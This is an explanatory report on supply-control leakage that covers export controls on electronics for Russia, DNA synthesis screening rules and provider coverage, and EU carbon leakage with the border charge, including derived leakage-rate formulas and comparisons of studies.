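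Before the war, coalition countries supplied more than half of Russia's imports of these goods, and China supplied 25 to 30 percent. The coalition's share depends on whether one counts companies or factories. Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2024) at the Kyiv School of Economics traced the listed goods that Russia imported from January to October 2023 in *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*. A dash means they gave no separate figure.

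| Stage | Coalition | China | Hong Kong | Turkey | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's headquarters | 44% | 41% | – | – | – |
| Factory | 21% | 63% | – | – | – |
| Final seller | 10% | 38% | 31% | 7% | 3% |
| Final shipment | 5% | 53% | 23% | 5% | 5% |

If an American company designs a processor and has it made in Malaysia, a distributor can sell it to a trader in Hong Kong, who ships it to Moscow. The processor never enters a coalition country, so coalition customs officers can't stop it. The foreign direct product rule may still make the last sale illegal under American law, but Bilousova and colleagues urged other coalition members to give their own controls the same reach.

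### The fall and the recovery

From January 2021 to February 2022, Russia imported an average of $1.04 billion of the listed goods a month. The monthly average was $565 million from March to July 2022, a drop of 45.5 percent. It returned to $1.04 billion from August to December, then was $932 million in the first ten months of 2023, 10 percent below the prewar level.

Even that 10 percent probably overstates the decline, because Russia stocked up before the invasion, buying $1.59 billion a month in the last quarter of 2021. Without that quarter, the prewar average is about $890 million a month, roughly the level of imports in 2023. Imports under a wider set of 485 product codes, which the researchers considered critical to Russia's military industry, recovered less and were still down 29 percent in 2023.

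Later work from the same institute seems to contradict this. The April edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) reports that imports of the listed goods fell by more than half for an extended period. The researchers no longer had complete Russian records, so they added up the exports to Russia that other countries reported. The UAE publishes no such figures by product, and the researchers think China and Hong Kong may be important sources of underreporting.

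The undercount has probably grown, because trade moved to places that report less and have reason to hide their sales. This would make the percentage fall look larger than it was. The Russian records are the better guide for 2022 and 2023. After that, the exporters' figures are more useful for spotting sudden changes in one country's trade than for judging the total.

### How much of the lost trade other countries replaced

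Demand for electronics rose during the war, so comparing imports before and after the invasion understates the effect of the controls. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares imports that the coalition had banned with imports that were still legal. Coalition members' lists differed, so the European Union might ban a product that Japan still allowed. Together, the bans covered 36 percent of Russia's prewar imports by value.

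Direct imports of the banned goods fell by 55 percent relative to the legal ones. Imports of the same products from countries friendlier to Russia, such as China and Turkey, rose by nearly 150 percent. Imports of these products from all suppliers fell by 27 percent through 2023. Other routes and suppliers therefore replaced about half of the loss (the leakage rate).

Russian customs records give both the country where a product was made and the country that shipped it. Using these records, Egorov and colleagues found that nearly all the increase in imports from friendlier countries consisted of goods made elsewhere. About two thirds of the increase came from factories in countries that had banned their sale to Russia.

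In *Decision to leave*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues followed brand names instead. Industrial and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) from brands in neutral countries replaced 23 to 39 percent of the lost Western trade. Western-brand goods sold through middlemen replaced another 20 percent. The total is again about half, but neutral brands make up the larger share. Part of the disagreement may come from definitions, since a Chinese brand's router made in Vietnam and shipped from China counts as neutral when goods are classified by brand but as rerouted when they are classified by origin. The split matters because the coalition can pursue traders who resell Western chips, but it has much less power over a Chinese company selling its own.

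### Goods that vanished on the way to Central Asia

Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan are in a customs union with Russia, so goods can move between them with few checks. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) uses monthly exports from the European Union and Britain from 2017 to 2023 to compare these three countries with the rest of the world, the months after the sanctions with those before, and sanctioned goods with other goods. Comparing the two kinds of goods helps because a general boom in Armenia, for example, would raise imports of both.

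Exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose by an extra 25 to 45 percent compared with unsanctioned goods. The new routes appeared within two to four months of the sanctions. There was no sign of a difference between the two kinds of goods before the war.

Many of these goods never reached the country named on the export papers. A truck from Germany to Kazakhstan can drive through Russia. If the driver unloads near Moscow, Germany records an export to Kazakhstan, but Kazakhstan records no import. The researchers compared the two sets of records and found a gap of more than $2 billion in both 2022 and 2023. This missing trade made up about half of the abnormal increase in exports to the three countries. The European Union restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023, and missing trade in those goods then declined somewhat relative to missing trade in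 other goods.

The whole detour replaced only about 10 percent of the direct exports that the European Union and Britain had lost, though the share was much higher for hundreds of individual products. Closing it completely would not have affected the much larger trade through China and Hong Kong. The detour also seems hard to keep closed. The Caspian Post's *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia's Wartime Trade* cites a report that shipments of some listed goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia increased in 2025.

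### The threat to foreign banks

In December 2023 the Biden administration authorized sanctions on foreign banks that handled transactions for Russia's military industry. Secondary sanctions like these punish foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned country, even if their own law allows it. A bank that ignored the threat could lose its accounts with American banks, and with them its ability to make dollar payments.

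Banks are a good target for pressure because a trader can close one company and open another within days, but the new company still needs a bank. A large bank also has far more to lose than it can earn from processing a few payments for chips. Some evidence of this predates the order. Chupilkin and colleagues found less rerouting in products whose buyers and sellers usually depend on bank financing.

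India is the clearest example of the threat's effect. In 2023 Russia imported $1 million to $10 million a month of one group of listed goods from India, including electronic components, navigation equipment and cameras. These imports reached $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August, when only China supplied more. A senior US Treasury official reportedly sent Indian banks a warning letter in July, and by September the imports had fallen to $7 million. The August peak came after the letter, perhaps because buyers had already paid for those goods. Risinger and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the threat, but they think Indian and Russian efforts to balance their growing trade may also have contributed.

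Malaysia's exports of bearings, optical parts and similar goods to Russia also peaked in August 2024, at $20 million, and were below $1 million a month for most of 2025. It is less clear that banks caused that decline.

The threat had no comparable effect on trade with China. The July edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) put China's share of Russia's listed imports at about 75 to 85 percent and found no immediate rise in the prices Russia paid there after the order. Some Chinese banks may have too little American business for the threat to matter. If so, pressure on banks elsewhere closed off Russia's alternatives and made it more dependent on China.

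### Higher prices

The import figures above are in dollars, so they can rise even when quantities fall. For example, the value of Chinese ball bearings sold to Russia rose by 76 percent from 2021 to 2024, but the quantity fell by 13 percent, according to a Bank of Finland study reported by Fortune (2025). The price per unit doubled. The study also found that prices of all export-controlled Chinese goods rose by an average of 87 percent for Russia and 9 percent for other buyers, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025).

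*Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) finds that by 2023, countries outside the coalition had fully replaced the coalition's lost sales, measured by quantity, for 73 percent of the high-priority products. This share counts product types, so a minor component has the same weight as a processor. Integrated circuits seem to have been among the hardest products to replace. Hong Kong became Russia's largest source of them, but its reported sales hardly matched what the Netherlands alone had supplied before the war.

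The price of high-priority goods from countries outside the coalition rose by 122 percent. Emlinger and Lefebvre attribute the general rise in Russia's import prices mainly to sellers taking larger profits. For the high-priority goods, however, their estimates imply that sellers charged about 45 percent more and that transport and insurance raised the delivered price by a further 53 percent. The new goods may also be of lower quality. Before the war, coalition products cost 78 percent more on average than similar products from elsewhere, which suggests they were better.

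By 2025 Russia was paying China about 300 percent more for listed goods than China's other customers paid. Yet its premium over world prices, across all suppliers, was below 50 percent for most of the war and declined in 2025, as Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) report in *Russia Pays China a Growing Premium for War-Critical Technology*. Both figures can be right because Chinese goods are often cheaper than the world average. If a Chinese component costs most buyers $10 and Russia $40, while the average world price is $30, Russia pays 300 percent more than China's other customers but only 33 percent more than the world price.

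The second figure better measures what the controls cost Russia, but both depend heavily on how they are calculated. One customs code can cover cheap and expensive versions of a product, and Russia already paid China a premium in 2021.

Delays are harder to measure, because customs records show when goods crossed the border but not when the buyer ordered them. Five months of low imports in 2022 must have held up some production. Extra middlemen and wary banks probably still slow deliveries.

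### Did the control hold?

The control did not keep Western chips out of Russian weapons. Ukrainian investigators had documented about 2,800 foreign components in those weapons by January 2024, and 95 percent came from companies based in coalition countries. Some of these components were probably in Russia before the invasion. But the Ukrainian government estimated that Russian missile production rose from about 50 a month in 2022 to about 115 a month at the end of 2023, so a shortage of parts was not stopping production.

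Emlinger and Lefebvre think that a partial coalition can't reasonably expect to block most goods, and that making them more expensive is a success. This is a fair standard for civilian industry. Egorov and colleagues found that Russian companies that had relied on the banned imports lost 14 percent of their revenue compared with similar companies, and about 20 percent in science and technology. Companies that had worked on military contracts also lost revenue.

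Higher prices matter much less for weapons because, as with fentanyl, the controlled inputs are probably a small part of the final cost. If a $1 million missile contains $10,000 of foreign chips, quadrupling their price adds only 3 percent to the missile's cost. Machine tools are a larger expense, and in 2025 Russia also paid China about 300 percent more for them than other buyers did. But they are the only group on the list whose imports have increased since the controls began.

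Russia also needs very little of the world's supply. Even before the war, it bought a nearly negligible share of the coalition's exports of the listed goods. China and Hong Kong buy so much from the coalition that shipments passed on to Russia don't show up in the totals. Adding a dozen small countries to the coalition would therefore do little to cut Russia off while China and Hong Kong remain outside it.

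## DNA synthesis: screening at home, providers abroad

The controls on electronics for Russia depend on customs officers and banks. Companies that make DNA to order can do most of the checking themselves, but few countries require them to screen orders, and a buyer turned away by one provider may be able to order from another abroad.

### How a provider screens an order

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units, usually written as letters. Synthesis providers sell anything from pools of short pieces, called oligonucleotides, to constructs several thousand letters long, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a paper from the American research consortium EBRC.

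Microbiologists spent $300,000 building the poliovirus genome from scratch in 2002. The materials would now cost less than $1,000, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from the Institute for Progress. Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, wrote the paper, and they want governments to make screening mandatory.

Suppose a hospital laboratory developing a diagnostic test orders a gene found in a dangerous virus. The provider's software first compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Under the 2024 US framework, the software examined stretches of 200 letters and flagged any whose closest match was an organism or toxin on a US control list. Sequences that also occur in an unregulated organism were an exception, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

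When an order is flagged, staff find out whether the customer's laboratory exists, whether it does this kind of work and what it wants the gene for. They may look at its publications and at sanctions lists. Usually they find a legitimate use and fill the order. If not, they can refuse it and tell the authorities. Jason Gammack, who runs the American provider Ansa Biotechnologies, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that judging a customer's reasons can be subjective. To address this, he proposes standards that auditors can check.

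Matching against known threats also works less well on new designs. AI tools from about 2023 could already redesign proteins of concern so that screening software missed them. Developers have since updated the software, and IFP considers the problem less urgent than the number of companies that do not screen at all.

### The consortium and its 80 percent

The industry began organizing its own screening before the US government issued guidance. In November 2009, five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Members agreed to screen every gene order and every customer, and to keep the records for at least eight years.

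People often credit the consortium with about 80 percent of world supply, a figure that dates from its founding. Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* attributes the figure to the companies themselves and describes it as a share of gene synthesis capacity. European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009) calls it a share of the synthetic DNA market, which can differ from a share of capacity because a factory may not use all its capacity. The world had only 40 to 50 gene synthesis companies at about that time, according to GEN, a biotechnology magazine.

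The figure has hardly changed since. SynBioBeta's *Bioeconomy Policy* later described the consortium as having grown since 2009 to represent about 80 percent of capacity, the same share its five founders had claimed. New members may have joined just fast enough to offset new competitors, but it seems more likely that nobody has recalculated the figure.

According to Alexanian, Berman and colleagues in *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, the consortium now has 34 members in nine countries. Some are not synthesis companies, such as IBBIS, a Geneva organization that develops free screening software. IFP counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, so the consortium includes at most 17 percent of them. It could still have most of the capacity if its members are the largest firms. But, as with precursors, capacity is a poor guide to whether a dangerous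 order gets through, because someone with a harmful purpose may need only a few small orders.

Much less is known about providers outside the consortium. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that IBBIS has mapped more than 700 providers worldwide, and that only 69 have screening an outsider can identify from public information. That share, about 10 percent, is a minimum because a company can screen without advertising it. IBBIS also interviewed researchers in 15 African countries, who reported little or no screening by the providers they used. Two of the paper's four authors work for IBBIS and SecureDNA, which supply screening tools.

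Gene-length DNA production is fairly concentrated. By IFP's count, 33 percent of the companies are in China, 25 percent in the United States and 11 percent in the European Union. Makers of short pieces are more scattered, and there may be up to five times as many.

In one test, 36 of 38 providers, including 12 of 13 consortium members, shipped fragments related to a pandemic virus. Consortium membership therefore doesn't guarantee enforcement. Experts disputed the test's method, but IFP reports that several unpublished studies, including one its authors collaborated on, also found screening across the industry inadequate.

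### Which rules bind whom

American policy began with voluntary guidance in 2010 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). The 2024 framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from providers that screened, but a provider could qualify just by declaring that it did (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Key Nucleic Acid Synthesis Policies*). In May 2025 a presidential order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework.

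The replacement policy came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main changes. Federally funded buyers must use certified suppliers, which must screen orders of 50 letters or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will also test suppliers instead of trusting their declarations. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

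These penalties give the policy much more force than the old framework had, but they apply only to people who take federal money. An estimated 25 percent of American research on human pathogens receives no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Someone planning an attack is also unlikely to seek it. A certified supplier may choose to screen its private customers too, but NTI notes that nothing requires this.

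The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. A new machine must refuse any job that verified software has not authorized. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that machines already in use are exempt. Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the move to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work.

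Congress could extend screening to everyone. According to Congress Docket, the Senate bill, S. 3741, would require binding rules within a year of enactment and make the providers it covers screen all orders. The House has a companion effort, H.R. 10197. NTI wants Congress to merge the two into a law that covers every company selling to American or foreign customers, regardless of who funds the research. California's AB 1864 would set similar requirements within the state, but Gammack warns that buyers could easily avoid rules that vary from state to state.

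The European Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025, would make screening compulsory and require companies to report suspicious transactions. The United Kingdom issued voluntary guidance in 2024. New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would create a system for approving providers and make it an offense for them to break the rules.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Reach across borders |
|---|---|---|
| US policy of November 2026 | Federally funded buyers | Covers their imports, but not other buyers' imports or sales abroad |
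| US Senate bill S. 3741 | Covered providers, for all orders | Depends on which providers the final law covers |
| California's AB 1864, as proposed | Providers within the state | None outside California |
| EU Biotech Act, as proposed | Providers and makers of benchtop machines | Depends on the final text |
| UK guidance of 2024 | Nobody, since it is voluntary | No binding effect on imports or exports |
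| Export lists in China, the US, the EU and other producers | Exporters of listed sequences | Exports only |

The control in the last row comes closest to being worldwide. Alexanian and colleagues reviewed the export rules of every state where they knew of synthesis companies, including China, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, and found that all of them listed some kinds of DNA. But domestic rules in many of the same countries list only whole pathogens. For example, a Chinese provider needs permission to send a listed sequence to Germany, but China's domestic list does not explicitly cover that sequence when the customer is in Shanghai.

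France, Denmark, Hungary and South Africa have domestic rules that cover some synthetic DNA. France requires permission to produce or transport sequences of more than 800 base pairs from listed viruses. The US domestic list covers only viral DNA that can produce an infectious virus by itself and DNA that codes for certain toxins.

In the drug cases, the trade often moved abroad because foreign controls were weaker. In DNA synthesis, the formal controls are often stricter on foreign orders than on domestic ones. But an export list works only if the provider checks the sequence, because a company that doesn't screen won't know that an order needs a license, and a customs officer can't tell what sequence a tube contains by looking at it.

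China matters most because it has the largest number of gene-length providers. IFP says China's leading companies have taken significant steps on biosecurity, and the consortium has Chinese members. Zakaria and colleagues find that providers in large parts of the Asian market still have no explicit duty to screen.

### Has supply moved?

So far, displacement in DNA synthesis is a prediction. Zakaria and colleagues argue that uneven rules encourage customers to place risky orders with less regulated providers, but they base this on policy documents and the IBBIS map and have no data on orders. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so researchers have no illegal trade to track between countries. For the same reason, nobody can show that screening has prevented an attack.

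Lawful customers could also move, because they may prefer a cheaper or faster provider. Gammack complains that companies that skip screening can win orders from those that screen. That is plausible, but he gives no figures, and his own company screens and would benefit if its competitors had to do the same.

Based on the available cost figures, price alone seems unlikely to drive many customers away. IFP says free tools have made sequence screening cheap, so most of the expense is in checking customers. One study put this at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210, so the human check adds 7 to 20 percent to the cost of one order, and the AI-assisted check adds less than 2 percent. If the provider checks a customer once and receives ten $70 orders, the human check adds 2 percent.

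This calculation leaves out delays and rejected orders, which may matter more to customers than a dollar or two. It also doesn't show how many customers would switch providers if screening raised prices by, say, 5 percent, and neither IFP nor Zakaria and colleagues estimate that. Providers with thin margins could find even a small difference hard to absorb.

American researchers routinely buy synthetic DNA from companies around the world, so a customer who wants to leave a strict provider does not need a smuggler or a foreign front company. This makes displacement easier than it was for most drug precursors. It is also harder to detect, because a foreign order is not suspicious in itself.

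In the only reported case of a company changing its behavior, a German provider told IFP that it had started using a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to remain eligible for American research grants. This is an anecdote, but it shows how a purchase condition can raise standards abroad.

Researchers should be able to gather better evidence after the American policy takes full effect in October 2027. They could compare federally funded buyers, who will have to use certified providers, with private buyers, who will be free to use others. If private buyers moved to uncertified providers soon after certified ones raised their prices or became slower, that would be reasonable evidence of displacement. Researchers would still learn little from it about attackers, who are very few and do not behave like ordinary customers.

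### How many providers would have to screen

IFP proposes that more than 80 percent of companies screen both orders and customers by 2030. This target is a share of companies, while the 80 percent that the consortium claims is a share of capacity. The target draws on a model that Sentinel Bio developed with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande. In the model, an attacker may give up before ordering, choose a provider that does not screen, get past one that does, or be caught and perhaps try again.

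As a simplified example, suppose 80 percent of providers screen orders, and each of these stops nine out of ten dangerous ones. An attacker who chooses a provider at random succeeds on the first attempt 28 percent of the time: 20 percent by finding a provider that does not screen, and 8 percent by getting past one that does. If only 20 percent of providers screen, the attacker succeeds 82 percent of the time. But if the attacker can tell which providers do not screen, the first attempt will almost always succeed at either level of coverage.

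Repeated attempts also weaken the protection. With 80 percent coverage and no consequences for a refused order, two random attempts give a 48 percent chance of success. Reports to the police and shared records therefore matter because they make a second attempt riskier.

IFP compares this with LoJack, a hidden tracking device that reduced car theft in American cities even though fewer than 2 percent of cars had it. The comparison supports keeping attackers uncertain, but LoJack also let police follow and recover stolen cars, which they can't do with DNA because it has no transmitter. In the model, raising coverage from 10 to 20 percent achieves very little, so DNA screening evidently needs far more participation than LoJack did.

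### Purchase conditions and import rules

Purchase conditions influence foreign companies by limiting access to a valuable market, much as the chemical weapons treaty influences non-members by banning trade with them. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American requirements could spread screening worldwide even without new laws elsewhere. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that companies that refuse to comply with mandatory screening would lose access to the largest synthesis market.

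This should work best on providers that already have many American customers or want them. A provider that sells only to laboratories in its own region would lose nothing by ignoring the rules. One that serves both markets could screen American orders carefully and the rest less carefully.

Buyers need to know which providers are certified, but IFP warns that attackers can also use public lists of those providers to see which companies to avoid. The University of California system and California State University, for example, have a dashboard of providers that meet the consortium's criteria. IFP prefers national mandates, under which an attacker has to assume that any provider in the country may screen.

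An import rule would go further than a purchase condition because it would require foreign providers to screen every imported order, whoever the buyer was. Like a border charge on carbon, it could stop foreign sellers from undercutting local companies that bear the cost of a domestic rule. It would be hard to enforce at the border, since officers would need proof that the provider had screened the order. Holding the buyer or the importing company responsible would probably be easier.

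Even a perfectly enforced American import rule would protect against only some attacks. It would not affect an order that someone in country C placed with a local provider that did not screen, and a virus released in C could still reach the United States. An importing country therefore has a reason to care about DNA sales within other countries, which it usually doesn't have for other controlled goods.

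### Free screening tools

Where providers don't screen because they lack money or expertise, sharing tools may help more than threatening to exclude them. IBBIS's Common Mechanism is free, open-source software that flags matches of 50 base pairs or more, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. IFP says SecureDNA's tool can screen even shorter sequences with few false alarms. With these tools available, IFP argues, no provider can credibly claim that sequence screening is too expensive.

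Providers that use the software still have to make the harder decisions themselves. Companies have kept their own lists of dangerous sequences, so one company might flag an order that another would accept. An industry consortium has now classified more than 1.1 million sequences as the basis for a common standard. Customer checks could become cheaper if researchers could prove a legitimate affiliation once and use the same credential with several companies.

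Free screening tools do not give a company a reason to use them. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which describes the Common Mechanism, concludes that providers need further incentives, particularly outside the United States. Zakaria and colleagues note that if a provider in sub-Saharan Africa or South Asia operates under a government with no screening policy, it may have nowhere to report a suspicious order and will get no official recognition for screening.

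They therefore recommend starting with a basic sequence check, simple customer verification, and a named person to handle doubtful cases. Demanding the most advanced screening immediately could make small companies give up entirely. However, a basic check will miss more, so these companies would still need to improve their screening later.

### Does a treaty already require screening?

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975. Alexanian and colleagues argue that the treaty already obliges its members to control synthetic DNA. Article I covers biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it applies to a virus built from ordered DNA. Article IV requires members to take any necessary measures to prevent people on their territory from making or acquiring biological weapons.

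Article X, however, bars members from hampering peaceful biology. A government would therefore violate it by banning DNA sales, but would neglect Article IV by letting anyone buy anything. Alexanian and colleagues conclude that members need to separate harmful orders from legitimate ones, and that screening lets them do so. They also cite Security Council Resolution 1540, which covers biological weapons as well as chemical ones.

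One objection is that the convention bans materials only when they have no peaceful justification. Almost any gene has some use in research, so on a narrow reading, Article IV would not apply to its sale. Alexanian and colleagues reply that governments already regulate materials according to what they are and who wants them, because people who plan to make a weapon don't say so. They treat this practice as evidence of what the convention means.

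State practice is mixed, though. Export lists support their interpretation, but most domestic lists omit synthetic DNA, which suggests that many governments do not think the treaty requires them to include it. At a treaty conference in 2011, Germany said its existing genetic engineering law was enough to deter people from developing biological weapons. In 2015, Iran objected to using new technology as a pretext for trade restrictions.

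The argument that states must do something about synthetic DNA is fairly strong, but the case that they must require screening is weaker, since Article IV leaves them to decide which measures are necessary. Alexanian and colleagues recommend that members formally recognize screening as consistent with the convention, which would not make it compulsory. The convention also has no inspectorate like the OPCW to check what members do. Resolution 1540 is more explicit about controls and applies to every state, but 18 years after the Security Council adopted it, only 40 percent of UN members had export lists for biological materials.

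## Carbon leakage and the border charge meant to stop it

An American import rule for synthetic DNA is still an idea, but the European Union already has a similar rule for carbon. Since January 2026, companies that import steel, cement and certain other goods into the EU have owed a charge on the carbon dioxide that foreign factories emitted in making them. EU factories have to pay for their emissions, and without such a charge some of their production could move to countries where emitting is free. Economists call this shift carbon leakage. The leakage rate is the increase in emissions outside the countries that price carbon, divided by the cut inside them.

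### Trade and fuel prices

Emissions can move abroad through trade. Suppose a European steel mill must buy a permit for every ton of carbon dioxide it emits, while a mill in a country without a carbon price pays nothing. The European mill raises its prices, builders switch to foreign steel, and the foreign mill burns more coal to fill the orders. This resembles the displacement of drug precursors, except that it is legal.

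Emissions can also rise abroad without any factory moving. When Europe burns less coal, oil and gas, world fuel prices fall and people elsewhere burn more. Böhringer and Rosendahl (2026), in *Understanding Carbon Leakage*, simulated EU climate policy and found that fuel prices usually cause more leakage than trade does, and that the two channels reinforce each other.

Some effects of a carbon price reduce leakage. For example, the price can encourage cleaner technology that then spreads abroad (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*). If that effect is large enough, emissions abroad fall too and the leakage rate is negative.

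### Deriving the leakage rate

A formula describes leakage through fuel prices. Suppose the world burns a quantity Q of fuel, and countries outside the coalition burn a share s of it. When the coalition cuts its use by a small amount R, the world price falls by a fraction x.

Two elasticities determine the result. The size of the outside demand elasticity, d, is the percentage by which outsiders increase their use when the price falls by 1 percent. The supply elasticity, e, is the percentage by which the world's producers reduce output for the same fall in price. Outsiders therefore burn s·d·x·Q more, and producers supply e·x·Q less. Total use has to fall by as much as total production:

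R − s·d·x·Q = e·x·Q

So R equals (s·d + e)·x·Q. The leakage rate L is the outside increase divided by R, and x·Q cancels:

**L = s·d / (s·d + e)**

For example, suppose the world burns 100 units of fuel, 40 in the coalition and 60 outside it, so s is 0.6. Let d be 0.5 and e be 0.7. The coalition cuts its use by one unit, to 39, and the price falls by 1 percent. Outsiders burn 0.5 percent more, or 60.3 units, and producers supply 0.7 percent less, or 99.3 units. Leakage is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7), or 30 percent.

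If more countries join and the outside share falls to 0.2, leakage falls to 12.5 percent. But wide membership doesn't help if producers sell the same amount at any price (e is zero). The price then falls until outsiders have burned everything the coalition gave up, so leakage is 100 percent. *Fossil Fuel Supply, Leakage and the Effectiveness of Border Measures* (Boeters and Bollen, 2012) uses this extreme case to show why assumptions about fuel supply matter so much.

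A coalition can also cut supply, for instance by closing coal mines. The price then rises, producers outside the coalition sell more, and buyers everywhere use less. Now s is the outside share of world supply, e is the elasticity of that outside supply, and d is the size of the world demand elasticity. Outside producers add s·e·x·Q and buyers give up d·x·Q, so the same steps lead to:

**L = s·e / (s·e + d)**

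The second formula swaps the two elasticities. When a coalition cuts demand, responsive producers reduce leakage because they cut output as the price falls, but when it cuts supply, responsive producers outside the coalition increase leakage because they expand output as the price rises. Controls on chips and DNA restrict supply, so the second formula applies to them. It also roughly describes the trade channel, in which European mills make less steel and foreign mills make more.

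Both formulas hold only for small changes, because elasticities can differ at much higher or lower prices. They also assume one world market and identical goods, but the replacement may be dirtier or cleaner than what the coalition withheld. If a coalition withholds 100 barrels of oil and outsiders replace 50 of them with oil that causes twice the emissions per barrel, the replacement cancels the entire emissions cut. To account for such differences, Prest, Fell and colleagues (2024) combined published elasticities with emissions data on 586 oil and gas fields when they estimated the effect of cutting production.

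### What the models predict

Most high estimates of carbon leakage come from simulations. Chen and colleagues found leakage rates from −8 to 90 percent in 25 modeling studies, with an average of 27 percent. In their statistical comparison, the leakage rate was about 5 percentage points lower when a coalition covered another 10 percent of world emissions. They cite one model in which leakage through trade falls from 28 to 3 percent if China joins the EU's effort.

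*How the EU's carbon price on imports strengthens climate policies globally* (2026) describes a model from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) in Germany. The model uses trade data for 43 countries and 56 sectors and an assumed carbon price of $100 a ton. Without a border charge, the EU cuts its emissions by 505 million tons a year, but world emissions fall by only 305 million.

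The OECD's *EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025) reports a simulation of the EU's planned tightening of its carbon market. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, used data on what industries in different countries buy from each other. That approach probably captures the movement of production abroad better than it captures changes in world fuel prices, which would help explain its lower estimate.

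In *Scaling carbon clubs under CBAM*, Hu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) simulated carbon clubs, which are groups of countries that price carbon and charge imports from non-members. They compared a large club that includes China and India with two smaller ones, the EU alone and a club of wealthy "leaders".

| Simulation | Who prices carbon | Border charge | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | EU | No | 19% |
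| OECD | EU | Yes | Below zero |
| PIK | EU | No | 40% |
| PIK | EU | Yes | 15% |
| Hu and colleagues | EU alone, or wealthy leaders | Yes | Over 50% |
| Hu and colleagues | Larger club with China and India | Yes | Under 20% |

The Potsdam model predicts that world emissions fall by 399 million tons with the charge, more than without it. With 15 percent leakage, that implies a cut of about 470 million tons within the EU. This is slightly less than the EU would cut without the charge, probably because more heavy industry stays in Europe.

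The models disagree widely about how much leakage would occur if the EU acted alone with a border charge. Different assumptions about fuel supply could produce a gap that large. For example, with s at 0.9 and d at 0.5, the first formula gives leakage of 50 percent when e is 0.45 and 15 percent when e is 2.55. The models may differ for other reasons, but a single leakage figure from a model deserves caution.

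In the carbon club study, the smaller clubs cut world emissions by less than 1.5 percent by 2040, and the larger one cut them by 13.5 percent. Much of the difference comes from China and India cutting their own emissions, and the rest comes from lower leakage.

China would lose 1.4 percent of its GDP by joining a carbon-pricing club, compared with 0.04 percent for the EU, so China has a strong reason to stay out even though its membership matters a great deal. Harvard-China Project's *Carbon-Pricing Clubs Could Cut Global Emissions* explains that letting members set different carbon prices would more than halve China's loss and turn India's into a gain, though world emissions would fall by somewhat less.

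### What researchers have observed

Studies of actual carbon prices generally find less leakage. *Does carbon leakage through international trade reduce the effectiveness of carbon pricing* (Teusch, D'Arcangelo and colleagues, 2024) uses satellite data to track emissions from steel and cement plants in 140 countries. It estimates that plants cut emissions by 1.3 percent for each additional dollar per ton in the carbon price. It also estimates the effect on imports with a gravity model, a standard statistical model of trade between pairs of countries, and finds that extra emissions abroad offset 13 percent of the domestic cut.

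This is the OECD's best-known estimate, but the working paper behind it, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade*, describes the calculation as back-of-the-envelope. A newer OECD paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, covers 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. The median leakage rate was about 3 percent, but a few sectors and small open economies had much higher rates, which raised the average to 14 percent.

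The two OECD papers differ on whether imports also became dirtier. Teusch and colleagues found that countries imported more, but found no sign that they shifted toward dirtier suppliers. The newer paper found that carbon taxes and trading systems raised both the volume of imports and the emissions per unit imported.

Chen and colleagues pooled three studies of how carbon markets affect trade and found no statistically significant effect. But four studies of investment together showed companies shifting it toward places without a carbon market, including French and German companies and companies in China's regional trial markets. The carbon price in the Chinese markets averaged only about $5 a ton, so even a low price may influence where a company builds a plant.

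The models predict more leakage than researchers have observed, partly because past carbon prices were low. They averaged $10.90 a ton across the steel and cement plants in the OECD data at the end of 2021, about a ninth of the price in the Potsdam model. The EU also gave its most exposed industries many of their permits for free, which removed much of the reason to move abroad.

Studies of trade also miss leakage through fuel prices. If European policy lowers the world price of coal, it does so for every country, so researchers have no unaffected country to compare against. The OECD's 13 percent and Potsdam's 40 percent therefore measure different things. The first covers trade in two industries at past carbon prices, while the second covers leakage through both trade and fuel prices across the economy at a much higher carbon price.

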